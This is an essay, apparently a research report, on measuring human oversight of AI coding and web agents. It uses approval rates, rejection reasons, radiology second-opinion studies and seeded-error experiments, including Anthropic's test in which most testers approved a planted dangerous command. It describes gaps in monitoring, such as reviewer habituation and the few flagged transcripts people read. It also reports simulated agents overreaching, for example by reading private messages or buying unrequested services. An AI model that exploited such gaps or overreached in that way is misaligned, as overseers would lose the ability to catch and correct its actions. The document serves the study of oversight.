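An approval rate of 97% can look like proof that nobody is checking. Anthropic goes some way towards this conclusion, writing that the rate suggests "many users are clicking through reflexively". To get from the rate to a rubber stamp takes several steps:

1. Users approve 97% of the actions in permission prompts.
2. A careful user would reject more than 3% of those actions.
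3. So users approve some actions that a careful user would reject.
4. They do this because they don't read the prompts, rather than because they read them and misjudge them.
5. So the review step makes no difference to the outcome.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review actions, because the number a careful user would reject depends on how many are bad. Anthropic says that most approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 1% of actions deserve rejection, users who reject 3% are rejecting some actions they should approve.

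If users do approve bad actions, the cause may be misunderstanding as well as inattention. A long shell command can be hard to understand, and a user who reads it and misjudges it needs a clearer explanation rather than a reminder to concentrate. Review can also be useful when the approval rate is high. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes an agent that tried to run a migration, a change to a database's structure, on a live production database. A person who approved 999 harmless commands and rejected that migration would have an approval rate of 99.9%, and the review would probably have been worth it.

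Most paid testers approved a dangerous command when an experiment put one among their prompts. This gives Anthropic better evidence of poor checking than the approval rate, which would also have been compatible with most testers rejecting the command.

In a hypothetical example, two companies' agents each propose 1,000 actions. One company has a good agent and a careful reviewer, and the other has a poor agent and an inattentive reviewer.

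| | Good agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions proposed | 28 | 150 |
| Harmful actions rejected | 27 | 10 |
| Safe actions rejected | 3 | 20 |
| **Approval rate** | **97%** | **97%** |
| **Harmful actions that go ahead** | **1** | **140** |

A careful reviewer and an inattentive one each reject 30 of 1,000 actions, but the careful one catches 96% of the harmful actions and the inattentive one catches 7%. In principle, anywhere from none to all of the 970 approved actions could be harmful. As with two doctors' readings, a 3% disagreement between agent and reviewer shows only that their error rates add up to at least 3%.

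A rising approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates look low beside the merge rates because reviewers can comment without approving or requesting changes, as they did in more than half of the earlier reviews.

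Yu and colleagues considered three explanations: reviewers had learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing workload had pushed them towards approval, or they had got into the habit of approving. They favour habit, mainly because the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. They argue that if reviewers had only become more trusting, they would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

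But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to discuss, so better code would also produce fewer comments and more approvals. The researchers have some evidence against this explanation. Approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, and approval of agents' work tracked each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. That counts against a general improvement in the agents, but a reviewer who has worked with an agent for months may have learned to give it better instructions, which could improve its code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, which they would have needed to tell habit from justified trust.

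Fewer interventions can accompany better results. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Whether a high rejection rate means good oversight

How often reviewers approve or reject actions doesn't by itself show whether oversight is good. A reviewer who rejected 40% of actions at random would look demanding, but if 100 of 1,000 actions were harmful, this reviewer would on average let 60 of them through and block 360 safe ones.

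Reviewers sometimes reject work for reasons unrelated to its quality. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass its tests, in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as someone else having already made the same change or the pull request being only a test. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

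Watanabe and colleagues found even less explanation for the 92 rejections in their study, 59 of which came with no comment or discussion. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises another study, by Ehsani and colleagues, in which most rejections came from abandonment by reviewers, duplicated work, and failing builds or tests. A failing test indicates a real fault, but the test may have found it without a reviewer's help.

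The reasons for rejection can change how two agents compare. Peralta and colleagues give figures for Devin, made by the company Cognition, and OpenAI's Codex:

| | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Human-reviewed pull requests | 3,380 | 3,989 |
| Rejected | 46% | 29% |
| Inspected rejections with a clear agent failure | 24% | 48% |
| **Estimated clear failures, as a share of all pull requests** | **11%** | **14%** |

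Devin's rejection rate is 17 percentage points higher than Codex's, but its estimated rate of clear failures is slightly lower. Each estimate is the product of the two percentages above it. The estimates are rough because the researchers inspected only 153 of Devin's rejections and 113 of Codex's, and about a third of these had no visible reason. Codex's true failure rate could easily be the lower one. Even so, the gap in rejection rates doesn't show that Devin's work was worse or that its reviewers were more careful. Peralta and colleagues suggest that the projects themselves differed, with some having stricter automated checks and contribution rules.

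If reviewers had to log a reason when closing an agent's work, choosing between "wrong", "unwanted", "duplicate" and "no longer needed", an organisation could at least separate rejections for alleged errors from the rest.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for oneself), disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article sets no rate at which they should override the system, and it doesn't make the override rate a measure of how good the oversight is.

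These obligations were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as reported in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Stand-alone high-risk systems include many used in employment, education and credit assessment, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, while most coding agents would not.

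Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about a person is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and extra safeguards apply when such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, comes closer than the EU to using override rates. Its guidance on AI and data protection, first published in 2020, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

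Under that guidance, routine agreement is a reason to ask for more evidence, which an organisation with a good system and careful reviewers should be able to provide. A minimum override rate would work much worse, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting harmless actions.

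## Correction: how often the second reader was right

Radiologists have a fairly standard way of counting corrections, the wrong outputs that review makes right. They take scans whose two reports differ, wait for surgery, a tissue sample or follow-up to show what was wrong with the patient, and check which report was right. The second report usually is, often by a wide margin.

### Who turned out to be right

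*Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016) covers 2,326 CT and MRI scans that came to an academic hospital over two years with a report from another radiologist. Three radiologists who specialise in bones, joints and muscles re-read the scans. Two radiologists in advanced training then compared each new report with the original and marked a difference as clinically important if it was likely to change the patient's treatment.

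The first and second reports differed in important ways for 610 scans (26.2%). For 407 of these, a pathologist later examined tissue from the patient, and the second report was right in 334, or 82.0%. The researchers used only tissue results that came after the second reading, so the specialists can't have known them. In the other 73 cases the second report was wrong, but the first wasn't necessarily right, since both radiologists may have named the wrong disease.

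*Second Opinion Interpretations by Specialty Radiologists at a Pediatric Hospital* (Eakins, Ellis and colleagues, 2012) compares the first radiologist's report with a specialist's for 773 scans of children transferred to a specialist hospital. The two reports disagreed on 323 scans (41.8%), and 168 of the disagreements were major. In one case, the first radiologist saw a build-up of fluid in a three-year-old's brain, and the specialist noticed the tumour causing it. In another, the first radiologist called a four-year-old's scan normal, and the specialist saw an inflamed appendix.

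To find out which reader was right, the researchers randomly selected 100 of the major disagreements, half from head and neck scans and half from body scans. They looked for a final diagnosis in tissue results, later scans or the patient's progress, and found one for 96.

| | Head and neck | Body | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second report right | 38 | 45 | 83 |
| First report right | 7 | 2 | 9 |
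| Neither right | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Eakins and colleagues give the second reader's accuracy as 90.2% (83 of 92) because they leave out the four cases where both reports were wrong. With those cases included, the second reader was right 86.5% of the time. The lower figure is better for counting corrections, since replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't correct anything.

Hatzoglou, Omuro and colleagues (2016), in *Second-opinion interpretations of neuroimaging studies by oncologic neuroradiologists can help reduce errors*, compared 283 pairs of reports at a cancer centre and found disagreements in 55 (19%). Three clinicians, who didn't know where each report came from, judged that the difference would have changed the patient's treatment or cancer staging in 42 cases (15%). Follow-up was sufficient to settle 35 of the 42, and the second report was right in all of those.

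A conference abstract from the same centre, *Second-Opinion Interpretations of Neuroimaging Examinations by Subspecialty Radiologists Significantly Impacts the Care* (Hatzoglou, Haque and Holodny, 2014), had given a lower figure two years earlier. It reported important differences in 61 of 285 scans, with the second reader right in 40 of the 43 that had a final diagnosis (93%). Both analyses started from 300 scans, so they may well overlap. The abstract doesn't mention blinded clinicians, and adding them in the later analysis may have reduced the number of differences that counted as important, which could have removed some of the second readers' three failures. The gap could also be luck, because a reader who is right 93% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting 35 out of 35. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that these specialists were right more than 93% of the time.

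*Second image interpretations change patient management* (Yee, 2018) reports the broadest figures, from a pooled analysis by Rosenkrantz and colleagues of 29 studies and 12,676 second readings. The second reader disagreed with the first on 32.2% of scans and was right in 90.5% of those disagreements. The patient's treatment changed in 18.6% of all scans.

Results from most individual studies are close to this. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* cites three. In Zan and colleagues' neuroradiology study, which found important differences in 7.7% of cases, the second reading was right in 84% of cases with a definitive diagnosis. The figure was 83% in Lakhman and colleagues' study of MRI scans of gynaecological cancers and 94% in Dudley and colleagues' study of patients referred to cancer surgeons.

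Researchers can only score the disagreements that later evidence settled, and second readers may have been right at a different rate in the rest. Multiplying 32.2% by 90.5% therefore doesn't show that second readers correct 29% of reports.

### Disagreements that nobody settled

In the musculoskeletal study, 203 of the 610 important differences had no tissue result. The second reader could have been wrong in all of them or right in all of them:

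lowest possible share right = 334 ÷ 610 = 55%

highest possible share right = (334 + 203) ÷ 610 = 537 ÷ 610 = 88%

This range requires no assumptions about the missing cases. At the bottom, if the specialists were right in only 334 cases and the first radiologists were right in the other 276, the specialists would still have made 58 more corrections than errors, a net correction of 2.5% of all scans. At the top, the specialists corrected 537 reports, and the net correction could be as high as 23%. That is a wide range for a study with 2,326 scans and a headline accuracy of 82%.

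The same calculation works for the other studies.

| Study | Important disagreements | Settled | Second reader right | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musculoskeletal study | 610 | 407 | 334 | 55–88% |
| Hatzoglou and colleagues, 2014 | 61 | 43 | 40 | 66–95% |
| Hatzoglou and colleagues, 2016 | 42 | 35 | 35 | 83–100% |
| Eakins and colleagues, random sample | 100 | 96 | 83 | 83–87% |

Eakins and colleagues checked fewer than a quarter as many disagreements as the musculoskeletal researchers, but their range is much narrower because they chose cases at random and settled nearly all of them. With a sample of 100, chance still adds several percentage points of uncertainty in either direction.

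The true figure is unlikely to be at either end of the range, and where it falls depends on why some patients had tissue taken and others didn't. Statisticians call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes partial verification, in which some patients never get the best available test, from differential verification, in which some get a different test instead.

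Blood tests for prostate cancer are a common example of partial verification. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. If researchers calculate accuracy from the biopsies alone, the test appears to miss fewer cancers than it does.

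With second opinions, it is harder to tell which way the bias goes, because the second report affects who has a biopsy. Suppose the first radiologist calls a lump harmless and the second suspects cancer. The patient will probably have a biopsy, which will reveal the mistake if the second radiologist is wrong. If the first suspects cancer and the second calls the lump harmless, the patient may never have a biopsy. A study that relies on tissue would then leave out some of the second reader's most dangerous mistakes and some of the most useful corrections. Lakhman and colleagues found that second opinions prevented unnecessary surgery in about 7% of cases. A patient who avoids surgery has no surgical specimen to prove the second reader right, which may be why these researchers also accepted six months of follow-up as evidence.

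Something similar could have happened in *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*. Second opinions on head and neck cancers changed the stage in 56% of cases and the treatment in 38% of patients, and they were right in 93% of the cases that went to surgery. That last figure would leave out any case in which the second reader concluded that the cancer had spread too far to operate on.

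Follow-up lets researchers include more patients, but it can lead to differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a large study of scans for blood clots in the lungs. In that study, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the best available test, an X-ray of the blood vessels called an angiogram. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot during follow-up. A small clot might clear up without anyone noticing, so a scan that missed it would count as correct.

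Researchers can sometimes reduce verification bias by giving more weight to the kinds of case that doctors seldom verify. In the musculoskeletal study, 331 of the important differences were in cancer cases and 279 in others. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tissue results were divided like this:

| | Important differences | With tissue results | Second reader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cases | 331 | 300 | 255 (85%) |
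| Other cases | 279 | 107 | 79 (74%) |
| **Total** | **610** | **407** | **334 (82%)** |

Cancer cases make up 74% of the tissue results but only 54% of the differences. If the unsettled cases in each row resemble the settled ones, the second reader was right in about 281 of the cancer cases and 206 of the others, or 80% of the total instead of 82%.

*Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and colleagues, 2025) develops more elaborate methods based on weighting. Such methods assume that results are "missing at random", meaning that the chance of verification doesn't depend on the true answer once the recorded facts about a case are taken into account. That could easily be false here. A surgeon who had examined the patient and privately doubted the second report might be more likely to take a sample, and the researchers would have no record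 of the doubt. Weighting also becomes unreliable when a few verified cases represent a large group. If doctors verify one in a hundred cases of some kind, a single mistake among the verified cases counts as a hundred.

The underlying counts changed between versions of the musculoskeletal study. *Second-opinion Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (Chalian, Del Grande and colleagues, 2013), an early conference abstract of the study, covered the same 2,326 scans but reported 472 important differences instead of 610. Only 102 of them had tissue results, compared with 407 in the published version. The researchers may have found more pathology records in the meantime or reclassified some of the scans, but neither abstract explains the change. Even if the second reader had been right in all 102 cases with tissue results, that would have proved only that the second reader was right in at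 least 22% of the 472 differences.

### Errors that both readers make

Like disagreement rates, these studies leave out any error that both readers made. In the musculoskeletal study, such errors would be among the 1,716 scans with no important difference between the reports, which the researchers had no reason to look at again.

Chalian and colleagues had tissue results for 580 scans, and the two radiologists' reports differed in important ways on 102 of them. The reports broadly agreed on the other 478, so comparing those reports with the pathologist's diagnosis could have shown how often both radiologists were wrong. Neither the early abstract nor the published one gives that number.

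If both reports were wrong on just 5% of the 1,716 scans, that would be another 86 errors, and the second reader's score would still be 82%. A study of disagreements can therefore estimate how many errors the second reader corrected, but not what share of the first reader's errors that was.

### Second opinions on breast biopsies

Elmore and colleagues avoided both problems in their simulation of second opinions, because their expert panel had diagnosed every biopsy, including those on which the pathologists agreed.

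Three of the 12 strategies gave every case a second opinion but assigned the readings by how many breast biopsies a pathologist handled. Ten or more a week counted as high volume. This table shows how often the final diagnosis differed from the panel's under four of the strategies.

| Cases that get a second opinion | One pathologist | With second opinions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Those where the first pathologist wants one or policy requires it | 24.7% | 19.2% |
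| Those the first pathologist calls invasive cancer | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All, with high-volume pathologists only | 21.5% | 14.3% |

The other six selective strategies, such as reviewing only the cases that the first pathologist found difficult or borderline, had misclassification rates between 19.2% and 23.9%. Low-volume pathologists working alone misclassified 26.4% of cases. Both strategies that gave them second opinions lowered this rate, and the drop was larger when the second and third readers were high-volume pathologists. The researchers deliberately included many difficult biopsies, so error rates in ordinary practice should be lower, and second opinions would have fewer errors to correct.

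Reviewing only invasive cancers was the one strategy without a statistically significant benefit. Single pathologists misclassified just 3.9% of the biopsies that the panel considered invasive, which left little to correct. Yet about two thirds of American pathology laboratories have a policy on second opinions, and most of those policies require one for a new diagnosis of invasive cancer. This is reasonable, since a wrong diagnosis of invasive cancer can lead to drastic treatment. But a company that reviews only its agent's most consequential actions may similarly find few errors there and miss many more among the actions it doesn't review.

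Second opinions also improved accuracy on cases that the first pathologist had not thought difficult or borderline, though by less. Pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of the cases, so getting one only for those cases would save a lot of work but would miss some corrections.

Getting a second opinion on every case reduced readings more severe than the panel's from 9.9% to 6.0%, but reduced readings less severe than the panel's only from 14.8% to 12.1%. For atypia, a category of abnormal cells that experts often disagree about, single pathologists disagreed with the panel on 52.2% of biopsies, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy.

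This is partly a limit of voting. If three pathologists each have an independent 30% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, their majority will be wrong 22% of the time. But if the question is hard enough that each has a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 78% of the time. Extra readers can correct one another's occasional mistakes, but they will tend to confirm a mistake that most pathologists make.

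### How much better the second reader has to be

In the simulation, high-volume pathologists benefited from second opinions by other high-volume pathologists, so a second reader doesn't always need to be better than the first. But a third reader settled disagreements, whereas a person reviewing an agent usually makes the final decision.

If the second reader always has the last word on a yes-or-no question, the first reader's answer makes no difference to the final error rate:

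net correction = first reader's error rate − second reader's error rate

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer then works out each answer independently, and the reviewer's answer is final.

| Reviewer's error rate | Corrections | Introduced errors | Reviewer right when they disagree | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 18 | 84% | 20 |
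| 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% | 50 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% | 100 |
| 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% | 200 |

The radiology results look like the top row, where the reviewer makes far fewer errors than the first reader. In the bottom row, the reviewer doubles the number of errors but still makes 80 corrections, nearly as many as the best reviewer. A company that collected examples of good catches would find many from either reviewer.

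Most of the second readers in the radiology studies specialized in the type of scan they were reading, and the studies often credit this for their results. AuntMinnieEurope's *Second-opinion gynecologic MRIs may prevent surgery* points to subspecialty training and focused expertise, but adds that the radiologists worked in teams devoted to particular diseases, which may also have helped.

Specialists aren't always more accurate, though. Geijer and Geijer include a study by Cascade and colleagues (2001) of 485,661 chest X-rays, in which chest specialists and other radiologists misdiagnosed at similar overall rates, although the non-specialists made more mistakes that seemed obvious afterwards. Geijer and Geijer warn that the study has several possible biases, but it suggests that a reviewer's job title is a poor substitute for measuring how often they are right.

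Second readers can also have better information. For their 2014 abstract, Hatzoglou and colleagues excluded 15 cases because the first radiologist had lacked earlier scans or tissue results that the specialists could see. Excluding them makes the comparison a fairer test of skill. A correction is just as valuable to a patient if it comes from an old scan. But if most corrections came from such records, sending the records to the first radiologist might work as well as a second reading, and would probably cost less.

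### What carries over to agents

A person who reviews an agent's work may have less expertise than the agent and less information about the task. Someone might use a coding agent because they don't know the programming language. The agent may have read hundreds of files before making a change, while the reviewer sees only the change and a short summary. The radiology studies give no reason to expect such a reviewer to be right in 80% or 90% of disagreements. A closer medical equivalent would be a generalist re-reading a specialist's report without the patient's records, and hospitals have little reason to set up such a review.

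Companies could hire experts to review their agents, but experts' time is limited. Johns Hopkins (2026) told colleagues in June that from 1 July its radiology department would give second opinions on outpatient scans from other hospitals only on request. It had routinely re-read those from other states. The department cited substantial growth in the number of scans and the need to serve its own patients promptly. A company whose agents produce more work every month could also run short of expert reviewers.

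One reason to be more optimistic is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't have written a booking website can still notice that it accepts a return date before the departure date. We can't learn much about this from the radiology studies, because a second radiologist has to interpret the whole scan again.

Reviewers also often know things the agent doesn't, such as what they wanted or which customer is about to leave. When Anthropic classified interruptions of its coding agent, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in about a third of them. As with the old scans, it may be better to give the agent this information at the start, but people don't always know what is relevant until they see a mistake.

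For these reasons, a reviewer who is less accurate than the agent overall can improve the results by intervening selectively. Suppose the reviewer with a 20% error rate stops redoing all 1,000 decisions and overrides the agent on only 30, where they have particular knowledge. If they are right on 24 of the 30, they correct 24 errors and introduce 6, so the total falls from 100 to 82. On yes-or-no decisions, overrides reduce errors as long as more than half of them are right, which is a much easier standard to meet than being more accurate than the agent overall.

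A company that checks whether its reviewers meet this standard faces its own form of verification bias. The damage from a harmful action may reveal that a reviewer was wrong to approve it, but usually nobody learns whether a blocked action would have done any harm. Incident reports will therefore show some of the errors that reviewers let through, but not the errors they prevented or the good actions they stopped.

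Finding out who was right is easier in software than in medicine, where a surgeon can't operate on a patient just to learn which radiologist was correct. A company can often run a blocked command on a copy of the system, or test both the agent's original code and the reviewer's version. It doesn't need to check every intervention. Eakins and colleagues learned a good deal from 100 disagreements because they chose them at random and settled 96. A company could likewise check 100 randomly chosen interventions, provided that whoever decides which version was right doesn't know which one came from the reviewer.

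## Detection: whether reviewers find errors that are there

Checking a random sample of interventions shows how often reviewers are right when they step in. It doesn't show how many errors they let through. For that, an organisation needs the detection rate:

detection rate = errors the reviewer notices and acts on ÷ all errors put before the reviewer

The detection rate is the number of errors reviewers find divided by the number present. The first number is fairly easy to count, but the second is harder because it includes errors that nobody noticed. Experts can recheck a sample of approved work, but this is slow, and experts miss errors too. Evaluators can instead plant errors, so that they know their number and location.

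### How to seed errors

A seeded error is a known error placed among real work to see whether reviewers find it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images airport screeners are watching. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory does not.

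Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, provide a good model for doing this with expert reviewers. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a hospital's breast screening service. Their method has five steps that would carry over to agents:

1. **Choose realistic errors.** The researchers used 50 mammograms from women with confirmed cancer and varied the type and difficulty. Some were older images that a radiologist had passed as normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight.
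2. **Include correct items.** The other 50 mammograms came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Without such cases, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.
3. **Insert them harmlessly.** The mammograms carried invented names and numbers, and the researchers kept the readings out of the official records. With an agent, a test can change the command that the reviewer sees without changing the one that runs. If the seed is a bug in finished code, someone has to remove it even when the reviewer approves it.
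4. **Keep them rare.** The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. No radiologist reported recognising one as a plant.
5. **Record the response.** The radiologists marked where they saw a lesion as well as whether they wanted more tests. A reviewer who rejects faulty code because of its formatting hasn't detected the fault.

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, a detection rate of 70%, and raised false alarms on 20% of the normal mammograms.

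Estimating a detection rate precisely takes many seeds. With 50, the margin of error on that 70% is about 13 percentage points either way. With 20 seeds and a true rate of 50%, it is about 22 points. Most organisations could therefore measure the detection rate of a team of reviewers but not of each person in it. Evans and colleagues also treated all 14 radiologists as a single reader, though their reason was that they couldn't control who read which planted mammogram.

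Seeded errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers find 30 of 50 seeded errors, and 12 real errors in the same period. If real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, those 12 are about 60% of the total, so there were about 20 real errors and reviewers missed about 8.

Reviewers can only detect errors in the work that reaches them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose seeding flaws across all of an agent's activity and counting those that get past every layer of checking. If automated monitors flag 90% of the flaws, and people look at half of the flagged ones and recognise 80% of those, the system catches 36% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8). The share of flagged work that people look at can easily be the weakest part of the system. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its internal agents' work each week, and people review about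 50 of them after further automated filtering.

Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by inserting failures into recordings of agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend planting errors, which they call canaries. They propose that a reviewer who misses one might get a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the results to judge staff. The method could also backfire if reviewers learned to look for the planted errors at the expense of real ones.

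### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

Anthropic ran the largest seeded-error experiment on people supervising an agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt didn't run anything dangerous.

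Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier, the program that makes these decisions in auto mode.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| **Total** | **937 (89.0%)** | **116 (11.0%)** | **1,053** |

The testers' block rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

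With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less certain that the result applies to developers at work. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. A developer whose own files were at risk would probably be more careful. But even developers who caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers would still approve most of them.

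Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. A company could address the first problem by choosing its reviewers better, but not the second. The decline over a session also comes from comparing different people. If testers who clicked faster were more likely to reach 50 prompts, some of the fall from 17% to 5% came from differences between testers rather than how long they had been working.

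Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in this experiment. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through prompts miss most dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about how the classifier would compare with them once false alarms are counted.

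*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) did include correct items, and its participants did much better. One group of 34 people, none of them software professionals, approved or denied every action of a simulated assistant during a scripted day. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The group blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones.

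These prompts described each action in plain English, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused under the study's rules. Any of these could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. But some of the approvals counted as misses may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

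### Code that passes its checks

A reviewer of finished work can examine more than a single command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two others, and in the remaining two had a silent defect, meaning an error that those checks didn't catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. Before handing the code over, they could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

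Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence ratings would therefore have been a poor way to find the bad approvals. Time was more informative. Participants took an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, although some of that difference may be time spent repairing the code.

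In one task, the program added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. For each silent defect, the researchers traced how far participants got towards finding evidence that would reveal it.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
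|---|---|
| Had a silent defect | 71 |
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Participant tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The test produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest loss came from untargeted checking. Nearly everyone made some extra effort, but in 23 tasks their checks were general ones, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work.

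Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

A visible failure may also have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second group had only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty.

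The study doesn't report whether any participants damaged code that was correct to begin with, though they could edit the code in all 72 such tasks with usable outcomes. It therefore shows how many errors review removed, but not how many it added.

### Wrong answers from a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did count false alarms. In the last of its three studies, 12 employees of a technology firm each judged eight answers that a web-browsing agent had produced, half of them wrong. For four of the answers, they had the ordinary record of the agent's steps. For the other four, they also had a new display that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. The published accuracy figures imply these counts:

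| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers identified | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Overall accuracy** | **72.9%** | **77.1%** |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants raised two fewer false alarms, which could easily be luck. They didn't detect any more errors. The new display did help them find errors faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271, but it also made them more confident when they missed one, perhaps because a list of green ticks looks reassuring.

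An earlier study, also with 12 people, tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may be due to task difficulty. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process more than the result.

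### Noticing an error and repairing it

In the first of the three studies, people asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. For the errors in a given set of outputs:

share corrected = detection rate × share of detected errors that the reviewer repairs

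For the aquarium prices, this product is 50% × 0%, or 0%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants noticed about 32 of the 71 silent defects, counting the two they repaired by another route, and repaired 28, so the product is 45% × 88%, or 39%.

The distinction between noticing an error and repairing it hardly matters for a dangerous command, since the reviewer can prevent the harm by refusing it. To repair a wrong price or a faulty program, the reviewer needs a correct replacement and may not have one. Sometimes a reviewer notices an error and accepts it. One user in the aquarium study's recipe task saw that the agent had found five of six tuna appetisers and thought this was "probably good enough". If reviewers notice errors but can't repair them, sending the work back to the agent or to a specialist may help more than training reviewers to look harder.

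### Why reviewers miss errors

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening. Developers describe something similar in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions. The study suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

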